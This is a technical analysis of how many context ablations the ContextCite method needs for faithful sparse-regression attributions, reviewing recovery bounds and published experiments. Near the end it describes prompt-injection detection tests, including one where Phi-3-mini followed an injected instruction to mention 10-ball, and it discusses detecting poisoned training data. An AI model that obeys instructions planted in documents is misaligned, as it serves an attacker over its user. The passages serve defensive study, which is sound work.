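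Masks of 0 and 1 raise a further problem if the regression has no constant. All columns then share a component, the total number of sources the mask keeps, and it dominates the data. Kueng and Jung (2016), in *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements*, measure this dominance by the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the average of XᵀX. For 0/1 masks drawn by fair coin flips, the ratio is d + 1, or 99 for 98 sources, compared with 1 for masks of −1 and +1. They still prove that random 0/1 matrices permit stable sparse recovery from order k log(d/k) rows. ContextCite does not really need this result, because its surrogate has a constant, so recoding the masks to −1 and +1 loses nothing.

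The constants in Kueng and Jung's guarantee grow without limit as the probability of keeping a source approaches 0 or 1, so the guarantee weakens for masks that remove almost nothing or almost everything. A mask entry with keep probability p has variance p(1−p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when p = 0.9.

Their result covers the case in which no weight is negative, and it allows error terms of any kind, including ones chosen to make the fit worse. It bounds the weight error by a constant multiple of the root-mean-square noise, and this bound does not shrink as n grows. The 1/√n improvement in step 2 comes entirely from assuming that noise and masks are unrelated, so that the noise averages out.

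### Could some other method need far fewer?

If the logit is linear in the masks, each ablation is a linear measurement of the weights. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) proves that stable recovery from linear measurements chosen in advance requires on the order of k log(d/k) measurements. Stable here means that the total absolute error of the k-sparse estimate is at most C times the smallest total that any k-sparse vector could achieve, which limits the damage from small weights outside the top k. The bound holds even if the measurements are random and the method only has to succeed three times in four for each set of weights.

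For fixed measurements, the proof is a packing argument:

- The number of clearly different ways to choose k sources out of d grows roughly like a power of d/k, with an exponent proportional to k.
- Around each choice, imagine a small ball containing all the ways in which minor weights could perturb it.
- The measurements map every ball to a region in n-dimensional space. If two regions overlapped, the same data could come from two very different sets of weights, and any method would have to be wrong about one of them.
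- All the regions fit inside one larger region of the same shape, and the number of separate copies that fit grows only exponentially in n. So n must be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of choices, which is k log(d/k).

The bound doesn't depend on the Lasso. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, a set of lecture notes from 2015, points out that the bound applies even to methods with unlimited computing power. Within this linear setting, a better regression on the same kind of masks can therefore improve the constant but not the growth rate. The bound doesn't cover adaptive methods, which choose each mask after seeing earlier results.

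The logarithmic factor is needed for stability when there is noise or the weights are only approximately sparse. For exactly sparse, non-negative weights and no noise, Kueng and Jung describe an older result in which 2k + 1 measurements of a special algebraic form are enough, regardless of d. Three relevant sources would then need seven measurements. But these measurements are not 0/1 masks, and it is implausible that the other 95 weights would all be exactly zero.

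The bound also describes the worst case. If the small weights are random and spread evenly enough, Do Ba and colleagues show that a number of Gaussian measurements proportional to k can identify the large weights among a set of well-separated candidates. Many weak sources with small, unrelated effects might resemble this easier case more than the worst one, but this may not hold for an arbitrary document.

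### A threshold with a known constant

For exact support recovery by the Lasso, there is a result with an explicit constant. Wainwright, in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, whose journal version appeared in 2009, studied designs in which every entry is an independent Gaussian number. When noise is low, the Lasso finds the exact support with a probability that approaches one if n is above roughly

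$$2k\ln(d-k)$$

and approaches zero if n is below it, as the problem grows.

The constant follows from a property of the Lasso solution. Define a source's correlation with the residual as the average, over the masks, of its ±1 entry times the prediction error. This correlation has magnitude exactly λ for every source in the fit and at most λ for every other source. Suppose the fit contains exactly the k relevant sources and the noise is negligible. The penalty has shrunk each coefficient by about λ, so the squared residuals sum to about nkλ². An irrelevant source's mask column is independent of that residual, so the magnitude of their correlation is typically about λ√(k/n). The largest of these d − k correlations is about λ√(2k ln(d−k)/n). The irrelevant sources stay out of the fit as long as this is below λ, which requires n > 2k ln(d−k). The penalty level λ cancels, provided it is small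 enough that no relevant source drops out.

This gives the following numbers of ablations for contexts of 32, 98 and 872 sentences, which are about the lengths of an average CNN DailyMail article, the Antarctic article and the longest TyDi QA article.

| Relevant sources (k) | d = 32 | d = 98 | d = 872 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 18 | 27 |
| 3 | 20 | 27 | 41 |
| 5 | 33 | 45 | 68 |
| 10 | 62 | 90 | 135 |

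For a news article, sparse regression needs at least as many ablations as leave-one-out when k = 5. For the Antarctic article at k = 10, the threshold is 90 ablations, only slightly fewer than the 98 leave-one-out needs. For the longest article, even ten relevant sources would require less than a sixth of the ablations leave-one-out needs. Sparse regression is therefore most useful for long contexts with few relevant sources.

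The figures are a guide rather than a proven result for language models. Wainwright proved his result in the limit of large problems, and his full formula adds k + 1, which is negligible in that limit but raises the figure for three sources out of 98 from 27 to about 31. At this size, the probability of success also rises gradually with the number of ablations. For Gaussian masks, no noise and no constant to fit, the argument above gives a probability of finding exactly the right three sources of about 21% with 18 ablations, 60% with 27, 77% with 32 and 92% with 40.

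Using a Gaussian threshold for coin-flip masks seems reasonable, because the derivation needs little more than independent columns with thin tails. *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) shows that the same threshold holds for Gaussian matrices when most of their entries are set to zero. *Universality Laws for Randomized Dimension Reduction* (2015) proves that, in a related class of recovery problems, the change from failure to success happens at the same point for a family of random matrices. Neither result is about the Lasso on ablation masks, so this evidence is indirect.

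When the other premises don't hold, the required number of ablations can be higher or lower. It is higher, sometimes by a lot, when the surrogate fits poorly or relevant sources have weak effects. A user who only wants the strongest source or a good ranking of ablations may need fewer than the table suggests.

### Why the theory does not yield 32

Cohen-Wang and colleagues briefly justify why 32 ablations are enough with the k log d argument. For three relevant sources out of 98, k ln d is 13.8. If the hidden constant is 2, the surrogate needs 28 ablations, so 32 are enough. If the constant is 10, it needs 138, more than the 98 that leave-one-out would use.

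The constants in the proofs are too loose to determine how many ablations are needed. Rudelson and Zhou give theirs explicitly but say they have not optimised them. For fair coin-flip masks and 98 sources, their theorem requires more than two million ablations to guarantee the restricted eigenvalue condition needed for the Lasso, whatever the value of k. Do Ba and colleagues' explicit lower bound for fixed measurements is only 1.5 ablations when k = 3 and C = 2, but determining three weights takes at least three.

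The sharp threshold is more informative, and 32 falls between its values for three and four relevant sources out of 98. But 32 ablations worked in experiments on contexts of many lengths, and 32 is below the threshold for three relevant sources out of 872. The theory does explain how the required number grows with context length. If 32 ablations are enough for a context of 98 sentences, then roughly 47 should be enough for one of 872, provided the number of relevant sources and the noise stay the same.

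## Misfit, weak sources and the settings of the fit

The thresholds in the last section assume that the logit is exactly linear in the masks, which is never quite true for a language model. The number of ablations needed therefore also depends on σ, the typical size of the surrogate's misfit, and on the smallest weight the user wants to find. It also depends on two settings, the penalty level and the share of the context that each mask keeps.

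### Where the noise comes from

A language model assigns a fixed response one probability under each mask, so running the same mask twice returns the same logit, apart from rounding in the hardware. The error term ε is therefore almost entirely misfit, rather than the measurement noise of an ordinary regression. The misfit arises because sources interact, and a sum of separate weights cannot reproduce an interaction.

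Suppose a response needs two facts from two different sentences, and its logit is 4 higher when both sentences are present than in any other case. If a fair coin flip decides whether each sentence is kept, the best linear surrogate gives each of the two a weight of 2 and has a constant 1 below the baseline.

| Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Logit above baseline | Best linear surrogate | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
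| kept | kept | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| kept | removed | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| removed | kept | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| removed | removed | 0 | −1 | +1 |

With mask entries of +1 and −1, this misfit is the product x₁x₂. It averages zero over the masks that keep sentence 1 and over the masks that remove it. The same holds for sentence 2 and for every other source, so the misfit is uncorrelated with every mask column. It is not independent of the columns, though, because the first two entries of a mask determine it.

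Once the masks are fixed, the misfit is fixed too. It therefore violates the assumption, usually made in textbooks, that noise averages to zero for any given set of masks.

This does less damage than one might expect, because the four-step proof in the last section depends on the noise only through the average of its product with each column. In the example, multiplying the misfit by column 1 gives x₂, which is another fair coin flip. In general, each product x_jε averages to zero over random masks and has a mean square of σ², because x_j² is always 1. Its average over n masks therefore has a typical size of σ/√n, as it would with independent noise.

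The misfit on some masks can be much larger than σ. Suppose four sentences state the same fact, and the logit falls by A only when a mask removes all four. This happens in one mask out of 16, and the misfit there is about 3.3 times σ. With 32 masks, there is a 13% chance that none removes all four sentences, in which case the data don't show the fact's effect at all.

Misfit also differs from measurement noise in that repeating the same mask does not average it out, so a user needs new random masks to gain information. A surrogate with interaction terms can account for some of the misfit, but it has more weights to estimate.

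### A guarantee that does not assume linearity

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, prove a version of the k log d result that allows for misfit. To find which training examples cause a given behaviour, such as a wrong label for one image, they train many submodels on random subsets of the data, record how strongly each shows the behaviour, and fit a Lasso to the results.

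They aim to estimate the average marginal effect, which is the change in behaviour from adding one example to a random subset of the others, averaged over subsets. They show that, with the right coding of the masks, the best linear fit has coefficients proportional to these effects, however non-linear the true relationship is. This holds because the columns are uncorrelated, so each coefficient depends only on how the outcome varies with its own column. When every example has a 1/2 chance of inclusion, they code the masks as +1 and −1, and the coefficient is half the average effect. This is the same β = w/2 as for context ablations.

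Write β* for the coefficients of the best linear fit. In the notation used here, their bound is

$$\lVert\hat\beta-\beta^*\rVert_2\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{k\ln d}{n}} ,$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. It holds for some penalty level if n is at least k(1 + ln(d/k)), which is 14 ablations for three sources out of 98. The constant C depends on δ and on the range of the mask coding, but they give no value for it. The underlying theorem comes from 2018 work on the Lasso by Lecué and Mendelson.

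The logit therefore need not be linear, and the errors need not be independent of the masks, which removes two of the five premises in the last section. Sparsity is still necessary, but it now applies to the average effects. Lin and colleagues call sparsity a strong assumption and extend the result to effects that are only approximately sparse.

The argument also applies to contexts because it concerns random subsets and a number measured on each, whether that number comes from training a model or running one. The bound needs adjusting, however, because Lin and colleagues measure behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. That scale limits the size of the misfit, so σ does not appear in their formula, but logits are unbounded. In the Antarctic example, the two largest weights alone span 92 logits, so rescaling the logits to fit between 0 and 1 and then converting back would multiply the error bound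 by at least 92.

Lin and colleagues planted poisoned training examples that made a model give a chosen wrong answer, then tested whether the method found them. A source was a single image in some tests and all the data from one user or web address in others. They used c·k·log₂ d submodels, with c between 8 and 48. In the table, precision is the share of flagged sources that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned sources that the method flagged.

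| Test | Sources | Poisoned | Submodels (about) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 images, "Poison Frogs" attack | 4,960 | 10 | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR10 images, 50 poisoned | 50,000 | 50 | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR10 images, 20 poisoned | 49,970 | 20 | 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
| EMNIST handwriting, by user | 3,578 | 10 | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| ImageNet, by web address | 5,025 | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
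| Amazon reviews, by user | 1,000 | 11 | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The method used far fewer submodels than there were sources in five of the six tests, but more than twice as many in the Amazon test. These results support using sparse regression to find a few strong causes among thousands, but the constant c is discouragingly large. Even its smallest value, 8, would mean 159 ablations for three relevant sentences out of 98, compared with 98 for leave-one-out. This probably overstates how many ablations are needed, because training a submodel adds randomness that a forward pass does not, and Lin and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of submodels that would work.

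They also tried a two-level design for sources that come in groups. They divided 300,000 reviewers into 300 groups, then sampled groups, and reviewers within those groups. With about 1,500 submodels, this design found 60% of the poisoned reviewers with nearly perfect precision, while the ordinary design had not yet detected any. Sentences in retrieved documents are similarly grouped, by document.

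Another of their techniques would need no extra model passes. For every real source, they add a knockoff, a column of random entries that has no influence on which data the submodel receives. If a real source's coefficient is not clearly larger than those of the knockoffs, it is probably due to chance. But the guarantee on the error rate is weak for short lists. With a target error rate of 10% and three sources selected, it allows 1.3 false ones on average.

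### The weakest source sets the budget

As in the proof, the largest chance correlation between the misfit and any of the d columns is about σ√(2 ln d/n). A source whose coefficient is smaller than this will not stand out from the irrelevant ones, so detecting it requires roughly

$$n\;>\;\frac{2\sigma^2\ln d}{\beta^2}\;=\;\frac{8\sigma^2\ln d}{w^2}.$$

With 98 sources and σ = 1 logit, a weight of 2 needs about 9 ablations. A weight of 0.69, which doubles the odds of the response, needs about 76. The same formula gives the smallest weight that a given number of ablations can detect:

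| Ablations | Smallest detectable weight (d = 98, σ = 1) | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.07 | 2.9 times |
| 64 | 0.76 | 2.1 times |
| 128 | 0.54 | 1.7 times |
| 256 | 0.38 | 1.5 times |

These weights grow in proportion to σ. If the misfit is 5 logits, 32 ablations can detect only weights above about 5.4.

The rule ignores leakage from the other relevant sources, so it is a minimum. The derivation of the sharp threshold shows how to add it. With misfit, the mean squared residual of a fit that contains exactly the relevant sources is about kλ² + σ², instead of kλ². Irrelevant sources stay out if the largest chance correlation with that residual is below λ, while the weakest relevant source stays in only if its coefficient, β_min, is above λ. Together these require at least

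$$n\;>\;2\ln(d-k)\left(k+\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta_{\min}^2}\right).$$

For three relevant sources out of 98 and σ = 1, this comes to about 36 ablations if the weakest weight is 2 and about 103 if it is 0.69, compared with 98 for leave-one-out.

The weakest source of interest determines how many ablations are needed, because the number depends on the inverse square of the source's weight. In the Antarctic example, the three largest weights are 58.1, 33.9 and 3.06. If σ were 5, by the simple rule the two large weights would each stand out after one ablation, while the third would need about 98. Planning around the average of the three weights, 31.7, would wrongly suggest that one ablation was enough for all of them. Thirty-two ablations can be plenty for finding the two main sources of an answer but far too few for showing that a third sentence had no effect.

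A larger effect does not always reduce the required number of ablations, because the misfit may come from the same sources as the effect. In the earlier example of two facts that the response needs together, doubling the effect from 4 to 8 would double both the weights and the misfit, so the required number would not change. The same is true for copies of a fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that linearity breaks down when many sources contain the same information, and under the rule, the required number rises quickly in that case. The table is for a fact that adds A to the logit as long as one copy survives, with no other source of misfit.

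| Copies | Weight of each | σ | Ablations needed to detect one copy (d = 98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A/2 | 0.25A | 9 |
| 3 | A/4 | 0.25A | 37 |
| 4 | A/8 | 0.21A | 101 |

More ablations bring the fitted weights closer to those of the best linear surrogate, but they don't improve that surrogate. The misfit's share of the prediction error, σ², therefore remains however large n becomes. In the example of two necessary facts, ten thousand ablations would only estimate each sentence's weight of 2 more precisely, although removing either sentence from the full context causes a drop of 4 logits. This gap is an error only if the user reads the weight as the effect of removing that sentence alone, which is a natural way to read an attribution score.

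### How strong the penalty should be

The penalty has to be large enough to cancel the chance correlations, so theory suggests a level of about

$$\lambda\approx\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln d}{n}},$$

which is 0.54 for 98 sources, 32 ablations and σ = 1. (The proof in the last section used twice this level, to be safe.) ContextCite's fixed penalty of 0.01 looks far smaller.

These two numbers are on different scales. The theoretical value is for masks of +1 and −1, and a penalty of 0.01 on 0/1 masks is equivalent to 0.02 on that scale. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' pseudocode passes 0/1 masks and unscaled logits to the Lasso. The documentation page *sklearn.linear_model.Lasso* advises users who want standardised inputs to add a separate scaling step before the fit. An implementation could add that step, which converts the masks to roughly +1 and −1. It could also divide the logits by the number of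 tokens in the response and multiply the weights back up afterwards. Neither step changes the method in principle, but each changes what 0.01 means. For a 30-token response:

| Masks | Logits | Equivalent penalty | Compared with 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | unscaled | 0.02 | 4% |
| standardised | unscaled | 0.01 | 2% |
| 0/1 | divided by 30 | 0.6 | 112% |
| standardised | divided by 30 | 0.3 | 56% |

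Dividing by length therefore raises the effective penalty from almost nothing to roughly what theory suggests. This is reasonable because the logit of a long response adds up the effects of many tokens. Its misfit is probably larger as a result, and a constant penalty on unscaled logits gets weaker relative to σ as responses get longer. Anyone who reimplements the method should check both steps before copying the 0.01.

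If the penalty is close to zero and there are fewer ablations than sources, the Lasso reproduces the sampled logits almost exactly, including the misfit, and it has to use irrelevant sources to do so. A rough calculation for 32 random masks and 98 sources, none of which matters, gives about 30 non-zero coefficients, with a typical size of 0.17σ and a largest value of around 0.4σ. A source with a coefficient of several σ would still stand well above these, so the strongest sources can still be ranked correctly with a weak penalty.

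A strong penalty has the opposite fault of shrinking true weights and removing small ones. Where columns are nearly uncorrelated, the Lasso reduces each coefficient by about λ, so a penalty of 0.54 takes 1.07 off every weight. A true weight of 2 becomes 0.93, and weights below 1.07 generally become zero. With 0/1 masks and unscaled logits, a penalty of 0.01 takes off only 0.04. That is negligible for the Antarctic sentence, whose weight is 58.1, but in the Robert Askin example, where the largest fitted weight is 0.0391, it would be half of the weight before shrinkage. No single λ suits both responses, because the right λ depends on σ.

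One remedy for shrinkage is to use the Lasso only to select sources and then fit ordinary least squares to those sources. This works only if the selection is right. Lin and colleagues compared their estimator with a method of this kind on MNIST handwritten digits with a few poisoned examples. The two methods had similar errors with few submodels. With more submodels, the error of the two-step method grew, apparently because the Lasso step had dropped a poisoned example and the second step could not restore it.

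#### Cross-validation with few ablations

Since σ is unknown in advance, users usually choose λ by cross-validation. They split the ablations into, say, five groups, fit the Lasso on four of them at many penalty levels, and measure the prediction error on the fifth, repeating this until every group has served as the test. This requires no further model passes. They can then take the penalty with the lowest error or, for fewer non-zero weights, the largest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

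With 32 ablations, each of these fits uses only 25 or 26 masks, fewer than the noise-free threshold of 27 for three sources out of 98. The error estimate is also imprecise. If the residuals are roughly normal, the standard error of a mean square over 32 of them is about 25% of its value. Leaving a source out of the surrogate raises the mean squared error by β², so the one-standard-error rule can drop any source with β below about 0.5σ, or a weight below σ. This cutoff is close to the detection limit for 32 ablations, so the rule is less crude than it looks. With 256 ablations, it can still drop weights of up to 0.6σ, even though weights of 0.38σ are detectable.

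Lin and colleagues used the one-standard-error rule because they wanted few false positives. With this rule, precision stayed high up to a certain recall and then fell sharply. Choosing the lowest-error penalty gave similar results overall, but precision fell more gradually. Cross-validation measures how well the surrogate predicts under random masks, so both rules suit a user who wants accurate predictions better than one who wants the exact list of sources.

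### How much of the context to delete

The information that an ablation provides about a weight is proportional to p(1 − p), the variance of a mask entry with keep probability p. The detection rule for any p is

$$n\;>\;\frac{2\sigma^2\ln d}{w^2\,p(1-p)}.$$

Masks that keep 90% of the sources therefore need about 2.8 times as many ablations as masks that keep half, for the same σ and w. In Lin and colleagues' bound, the required number of submodels is likewise proportional to the average of 1/(p(1 − p)).

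But σ and w also change with p, and whether this raises or lowers the number of ablations needed depends on how the sources interact. If the response needs two facts together, switching from masks that keep half the sources to masks that keep 90% raises each weight from 0.5A to 0.9A and cuts the misfit from 0.25A to 0.09A. By the rule, the fit then needs one ninth as many ablations. If the two sources are copies of one fact, the misfit falls by the same amount, but each weight falls from 0.5A to 0.1A because the other copy nearly always survives, so the fit needs nine times as many ablations.

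With more copies, deleting most of the context can reduce the number of ablations needed. For four copies, masks that keep only 20% of the sources give each copy a weight of 0.51A instead of 0.125A, and the rule then requires 16 ablations instead of 101. Similarly, in one of Lin and colleagues' poisoning tests, removing a random half of the training data had no effect on the model's behaviour, which changed only when subsets contained between about 10% and 50% of the data. They vary p from one subset to the next because they can't know in advance which p will reveal the effect.

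Half masks are a sensible default when nothing is known about the interactions. They provide the most information per ablation for a given misfit, and they treat facts needed together and duplicated facts evenly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say their estimation method differs from that of datamodels, which delete a fixed proportion of the training data, only in how masks are sampled. A user who mainly wants to know the effect of removing one sentence has a reason to keep more than half, since those masks are closer to the full context, while a user who expects a lot of repetition has a reason to keep less.

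The keep probability also affects how much the penalty shrinks each weight. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* shows that the proportion of ones in a binary column influences its fitted coefficient, and that this effect depends on how the user scales the columns. With 0/1 masks, the Lasso reduces each weight by roughly λ/(p(1 − p)), which is 4λ for masks that keep half the sources and 11λ for masks that keep 90%. Standardising the columns narrows the gap, with reductions of 2λ and 3.3λ. Dividing each column by its variance removes the gap but makes the estimates more variable.

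This matters slightly even for half masks, because the share of masks that include a source varies by chance. With 32 masks and 98 sources, about two sources will appear in 9 or fewer masks or in 23 or more. The penalty takes about a quarter more off their weights than off the weight of a source that appears in exactly 16. The difference is negligible at a penalty of 0.01 on 0/1 masks and unscaled logits, but at the penalty that theory suggests, it could determine whether a weak source stays in the fit.

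### Why not weight the ablations as Kernel SHAP does?

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the best-known alternative to an average over half masks. It averages a source's marginal effect over subsets in which every size, from empty to nearly full, counts equally. Kernel SHAP estimates it with a weighted regression, in which a mask that keeps s of the d sources has weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)} .$$

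The masks of size s together have a weight proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), which is largest at the two extremes. For 98 sources, a fifth of the total weight belongs to masks that keep or remove just one source. Such masks provide little information about most of the source weights. The variance of a mask entry, averaged using the mask weights, is 0.096, compared with 0.25 for half masks. By the detection rule, the fit therefore needs about 2.6 times as many ablations for the same misfit and source weights.

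The regression could instead apply Kernel SHAP's weights to masks drawn by fair coin flips, but then a few masks would count for far more than the rest. A mask that keeps 40 of 98 sentences would have more than five times the weight of one that keeps 49, although both are common. The fit would effectively use fewer ablations than the user ran.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two estimators by top-k log-probability drop, using a standard software package for Kernel SHAP. Their own estimator found more influential sources throughout, and its advantage was clearest with few ablations. This fits the explanation above, since a less informative set of masks should do the most harm when there are few masks.

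However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, because Kernel SHAP also estimates a different quantity, and even exact Shapley values need not give the largest top-k drop. The two methods may also use the Lasso differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe Kernel SHAP as a Lasso on weighted samples, while Lin and colleagues describe its sparse version as a Lasso filter followed by ordinary regression.

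Lin and colleagues' tests suggest that sparse regression can estimate Shapley values efficiently when the masks are chosen carefully. They draw p uniformly but exclude values close to 0 and 1, where 1/(p(1 − p)) becomes so large that their bound fails. On simulated data and on MNIST, this estimator's error fell fastest at small sample sizes. With more than 50 times as many submodels as sources, Kernel SHAP without the Lasso was slightly more accurate on MNIST, probably because the true values were only approximately sparse. No one attributing a response to its context would run that many ablations, because leave-one-out would give the exact effect of removing each source with a fiftieth as many.

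## What experiments on language models report

The number of ablations needed in theory depends on k, σ and the weakest weight of interest, none of which a user knows in advance. Experimenters have instead fixed a number, usually between 32 and 256, and measured how well the surrogate performs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this on five datasets, and later papers have reused their settings.

### The Antarctic response

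Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the surrogate's predictions with the model's actual logits under random masks for the question about Antarctic weather. The results fall into four clusters, one for each way of keeping or removing the Peninsula and McMurdo sentences. Removing both lowers the logit by about the sum of the drops from removing each alone, so a linear surrogate fits well.

This is close to a best case for 32 ablations. Two sources dominate, their effects are additive, and each of the four combinations of keeping or removing them appears in about eight of the 32 masks. With weights of 58.1 and 33.9, the predicted clusters are at least 24 logits apart. The noise-free threshold for two relevant sources out of 98 is only 18 ablations.

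The example also shows that a high score can reveal little about weaker sources. A surrogate with only the two large weights would predict four different values. If the clusters do not overlap, it would still have an LDS of about 0.97, because it would correctly order every pair of masks from different clusters. The other 96 sentences together could raise the score by at most 0.03.

### Lasso against least squares

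Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether sparsity reduces the number of ablations needed. They fitted a Lasso and ordinary least squares to the same kind of data, using different numbers of ablations, and measured each method's root-mean-square error on held-out masks, averaged over the response sentences. They used the same Llama-3-8B responses, from CNN DailyMail and Natural Questions, as in their count of relevant sources. The Lasso produced an accurate surrogate with only a few ablations, while least squares needed more.

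The table shows how large the difference could be, using a standard formula for regression on normally distributed columns that should be roughly right for coin-flip masks. It gives the expected prediction error in units of σ, so 1.00 is the best any linear surrogate can do. The last row is for an ideal sparse fit that already knows which three sources matter.

| Fit | Ablations | Error, 32 sources | Error, 103 sources |
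|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 64 | 1.45 | no unique fit |
| Least squares | 128 | 1.16 | 2.35 |
| Least squares | 256 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Three known sources | 32 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

With 32 ablations, the ideal sparse fit is as accurate as least squares with 256 for a news article of average length, and clearly more accurate for an average Natural Questions article. A real Lasso has to find the three sources first, so its error will be higher than the error in the last row.

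The experiment supports using a penalty when ablations are scarce, but it is weaker evidence that the benefit comes from sparsity. Least squares does badly whenever the number of ablations is close to the number of sources, and almost any method that shrinks the weights would beat it there. Ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, would have been a more informative comparison. If ridge did as well as the Lasso, the benefit would come from shrinkage in general, and the k log d argument would not explain it.

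The average may also depend heavily on a minority of sentences, because errors in logits are larger for responses with larger effects. The largest weights in the paper's examples range from 0.0391 to 58.1, so a surrogate could be useless for many sentences with small effects without changing the average much.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used 256 ablations to plot predicted against actual logits for random examples from CNN DailyMail, Natural Questions and TyDi QA, and found the linear surrogate broadly faithful. Using that many ablations is a sensible way to check linearity because it reduces the sampling error in the weights, but it doesn't show that 32 would have given the same fit.

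### Scores from 32 to 256 ablations

The main comparison uses up to 1,000 random validation examples from each of TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail. Cohen-Wang and colleagues generated responses with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They attributed each sentence of a response separately, using 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations, then averaged the top-1, top-3 and top-5 drops and the LDS across sentences. An appendix adds Mistral-7B and MS MARCO, in which the model answers Bing search queries using passages from retrieved web pages.

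They compared the surrogate with four other ways to score a source:

- leave-one-out;
- the average attention that the response's tokens pay to the source, over all heads and layers;
- the size of the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the source's tokens;
- the similarity between an embedding of the source and one of the response sentence.

With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four baselines across the datasets and models. The attention baseline came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. More ablations improved ContextCite's scores.

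Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude from this evidence that "32 context ablations suffice" for a faithful surrogate. The claim is reasonable if it means that 32 ablations are enough to beat the alternatives on average. It does not mean that the scores had stopped improving at 32 or that 32 is the minimum. The comparison included no smaller number, and 16 ablations might also have beaten the other methods.

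The methods also differ greatly in how much compute they need. Attention and gradients need about one pass through the model, and embedding similarity needs none. ContextCite produces better attributions than these methods with 32 passes, but this comparison doesn't show how many passes an accurate surrogate needs.

Leave-one-out is the more interesting baseline for ContextCite because it also uses ablations. On CNN DailyMail, the two methods take almost the same amount of compute. ContextCite cannot beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, but for the top-3 and top-5 drops, leave-one-out can miss facts that appear more than once.

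LDS favours ContextCite because the score tests predictions on masks that remove about half of the context, and ContextCite fits its weights to masks of the same kind. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one source from the full context. If sources interact, its scores can be exactly right for single removals and still have a low LDS. ContextCite's advantage on LDS therefore matters less to a user who wants to know what one deletion would do.

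LDS also has a ceiling that more ablations cannot raise. If the linear part of the logit has a variance of 3 and the misfit has a variance of 1, even predictions from perfect linear weights correlate with the actual logits at only about 0.87, and the rank correlation would be similar. A score that levels off as ablations increase would therefore show that the weights had settled, but the misfit could still be large.

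A high average can also hide failures on individual responses. With 1,000 examples, the mean score is precise, but a user is attributing one response. A mean LDS of 0.8 could come from scores near 0.8 on every response, or from near-perfect scores on most responses and very poor ones on the rest. The advice on how many ablations to use would differ between these cases, because in the second, most users would need no more than 32 and a few would need far more.

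#### The larger model

Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Llama-3-70B on 1,000 examples each from CNN DailyMail and HotpotQA. To save compute, they used only 32 ablations and compared ContextCite with fewer methods. ContextCite again did best, which suggests that it also works for a model almost nine times as large. Both datasets have short contexts, so the experiment does not show how the number of ablations needed grows with context length.

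One question, about a musician who had worked with King Crimson, appears in the examples for both Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. The largest weight was 1.82 with the 8B model and 7.96 with the 70B model. The two responses are worded slightly differently, and a single example can't establish a trend. But the number of ablations needed to detect a sentence's effect may differ between models given the same text.

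### Where the experiments used more than 32

ContextCite's two question-answering applications used 256 ablations. In the first, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sources for one of its answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. The probability Llama assigned to "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones much better than when it was given the whole context. The second application extended the deletion test from the discussion of k by generating a new answer from only the top sources, which improved the average F1 score on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Both applications used 1,000 examples from each dataset.

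HotpotQA contexts average 42 sentences, and none in the sample has more than 94, so 256 ablations are about six times the average and more than twice the maximum. Ordinary least squares would have had enough data, and leave-one-out would have needed far fewer ablations. For Natural Questions, 256 is about 2.5 times the average number of sentences. These applications show that good attributions are useful, but not that a small number of ablations produces attributions good enough for the same purposes.

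Another application is finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's response. In tests with Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. With Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 attacks produced by an optimisation algorithm. The description of these tests omits the number of ablations. A successful injection is easy to find because one source changes most of the response.

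More ablations would probably not have prevented the failures. In one, the injected sentence was an instruction to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a Japanese player. Phi-3-mini did so but took most of its answer from the real article, so other sentences scored higher and the injection ranked in the top three but not first. In another, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York State, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a man who had set himself on fire. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the attack, so the attribution may well have been right.

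### Few ablations or few sentences?

The datasets differ by a factor of five in average length. The last two columns use the noise-free threshold, 2k ln(d − k), at the average length.

| Dataset | Average sentences | Maximum | 32 as a share of the average | Threshold, k = 3 | Threshold, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN DailyMail | 32.4 | 172 | 99% | 20 | 33 |
| MS MARCO | 36.0 | 95 | 89% | 21 | 34 |
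| HotpotQA | 42.0 | 94 | 76% | 22 | 36 |
| Natural Questions | 103.3 | 353 | 31% | 28 | 46 |
| TyDi QA | 165.8 | 872 | 19% | 31 | 51 |

On the first three datasets, 32 ablations are nearly as many as there are sentences, so good results there are weak evidence on whether the required number grows more slowly than d. Stronger evidence has to come from Natural Questions and TyDi QA. Natural Questions is used in the test of Lasso against least squares and in the applications, while TyDi QA is the long dataset in the comparison of top-k drop and LDS.

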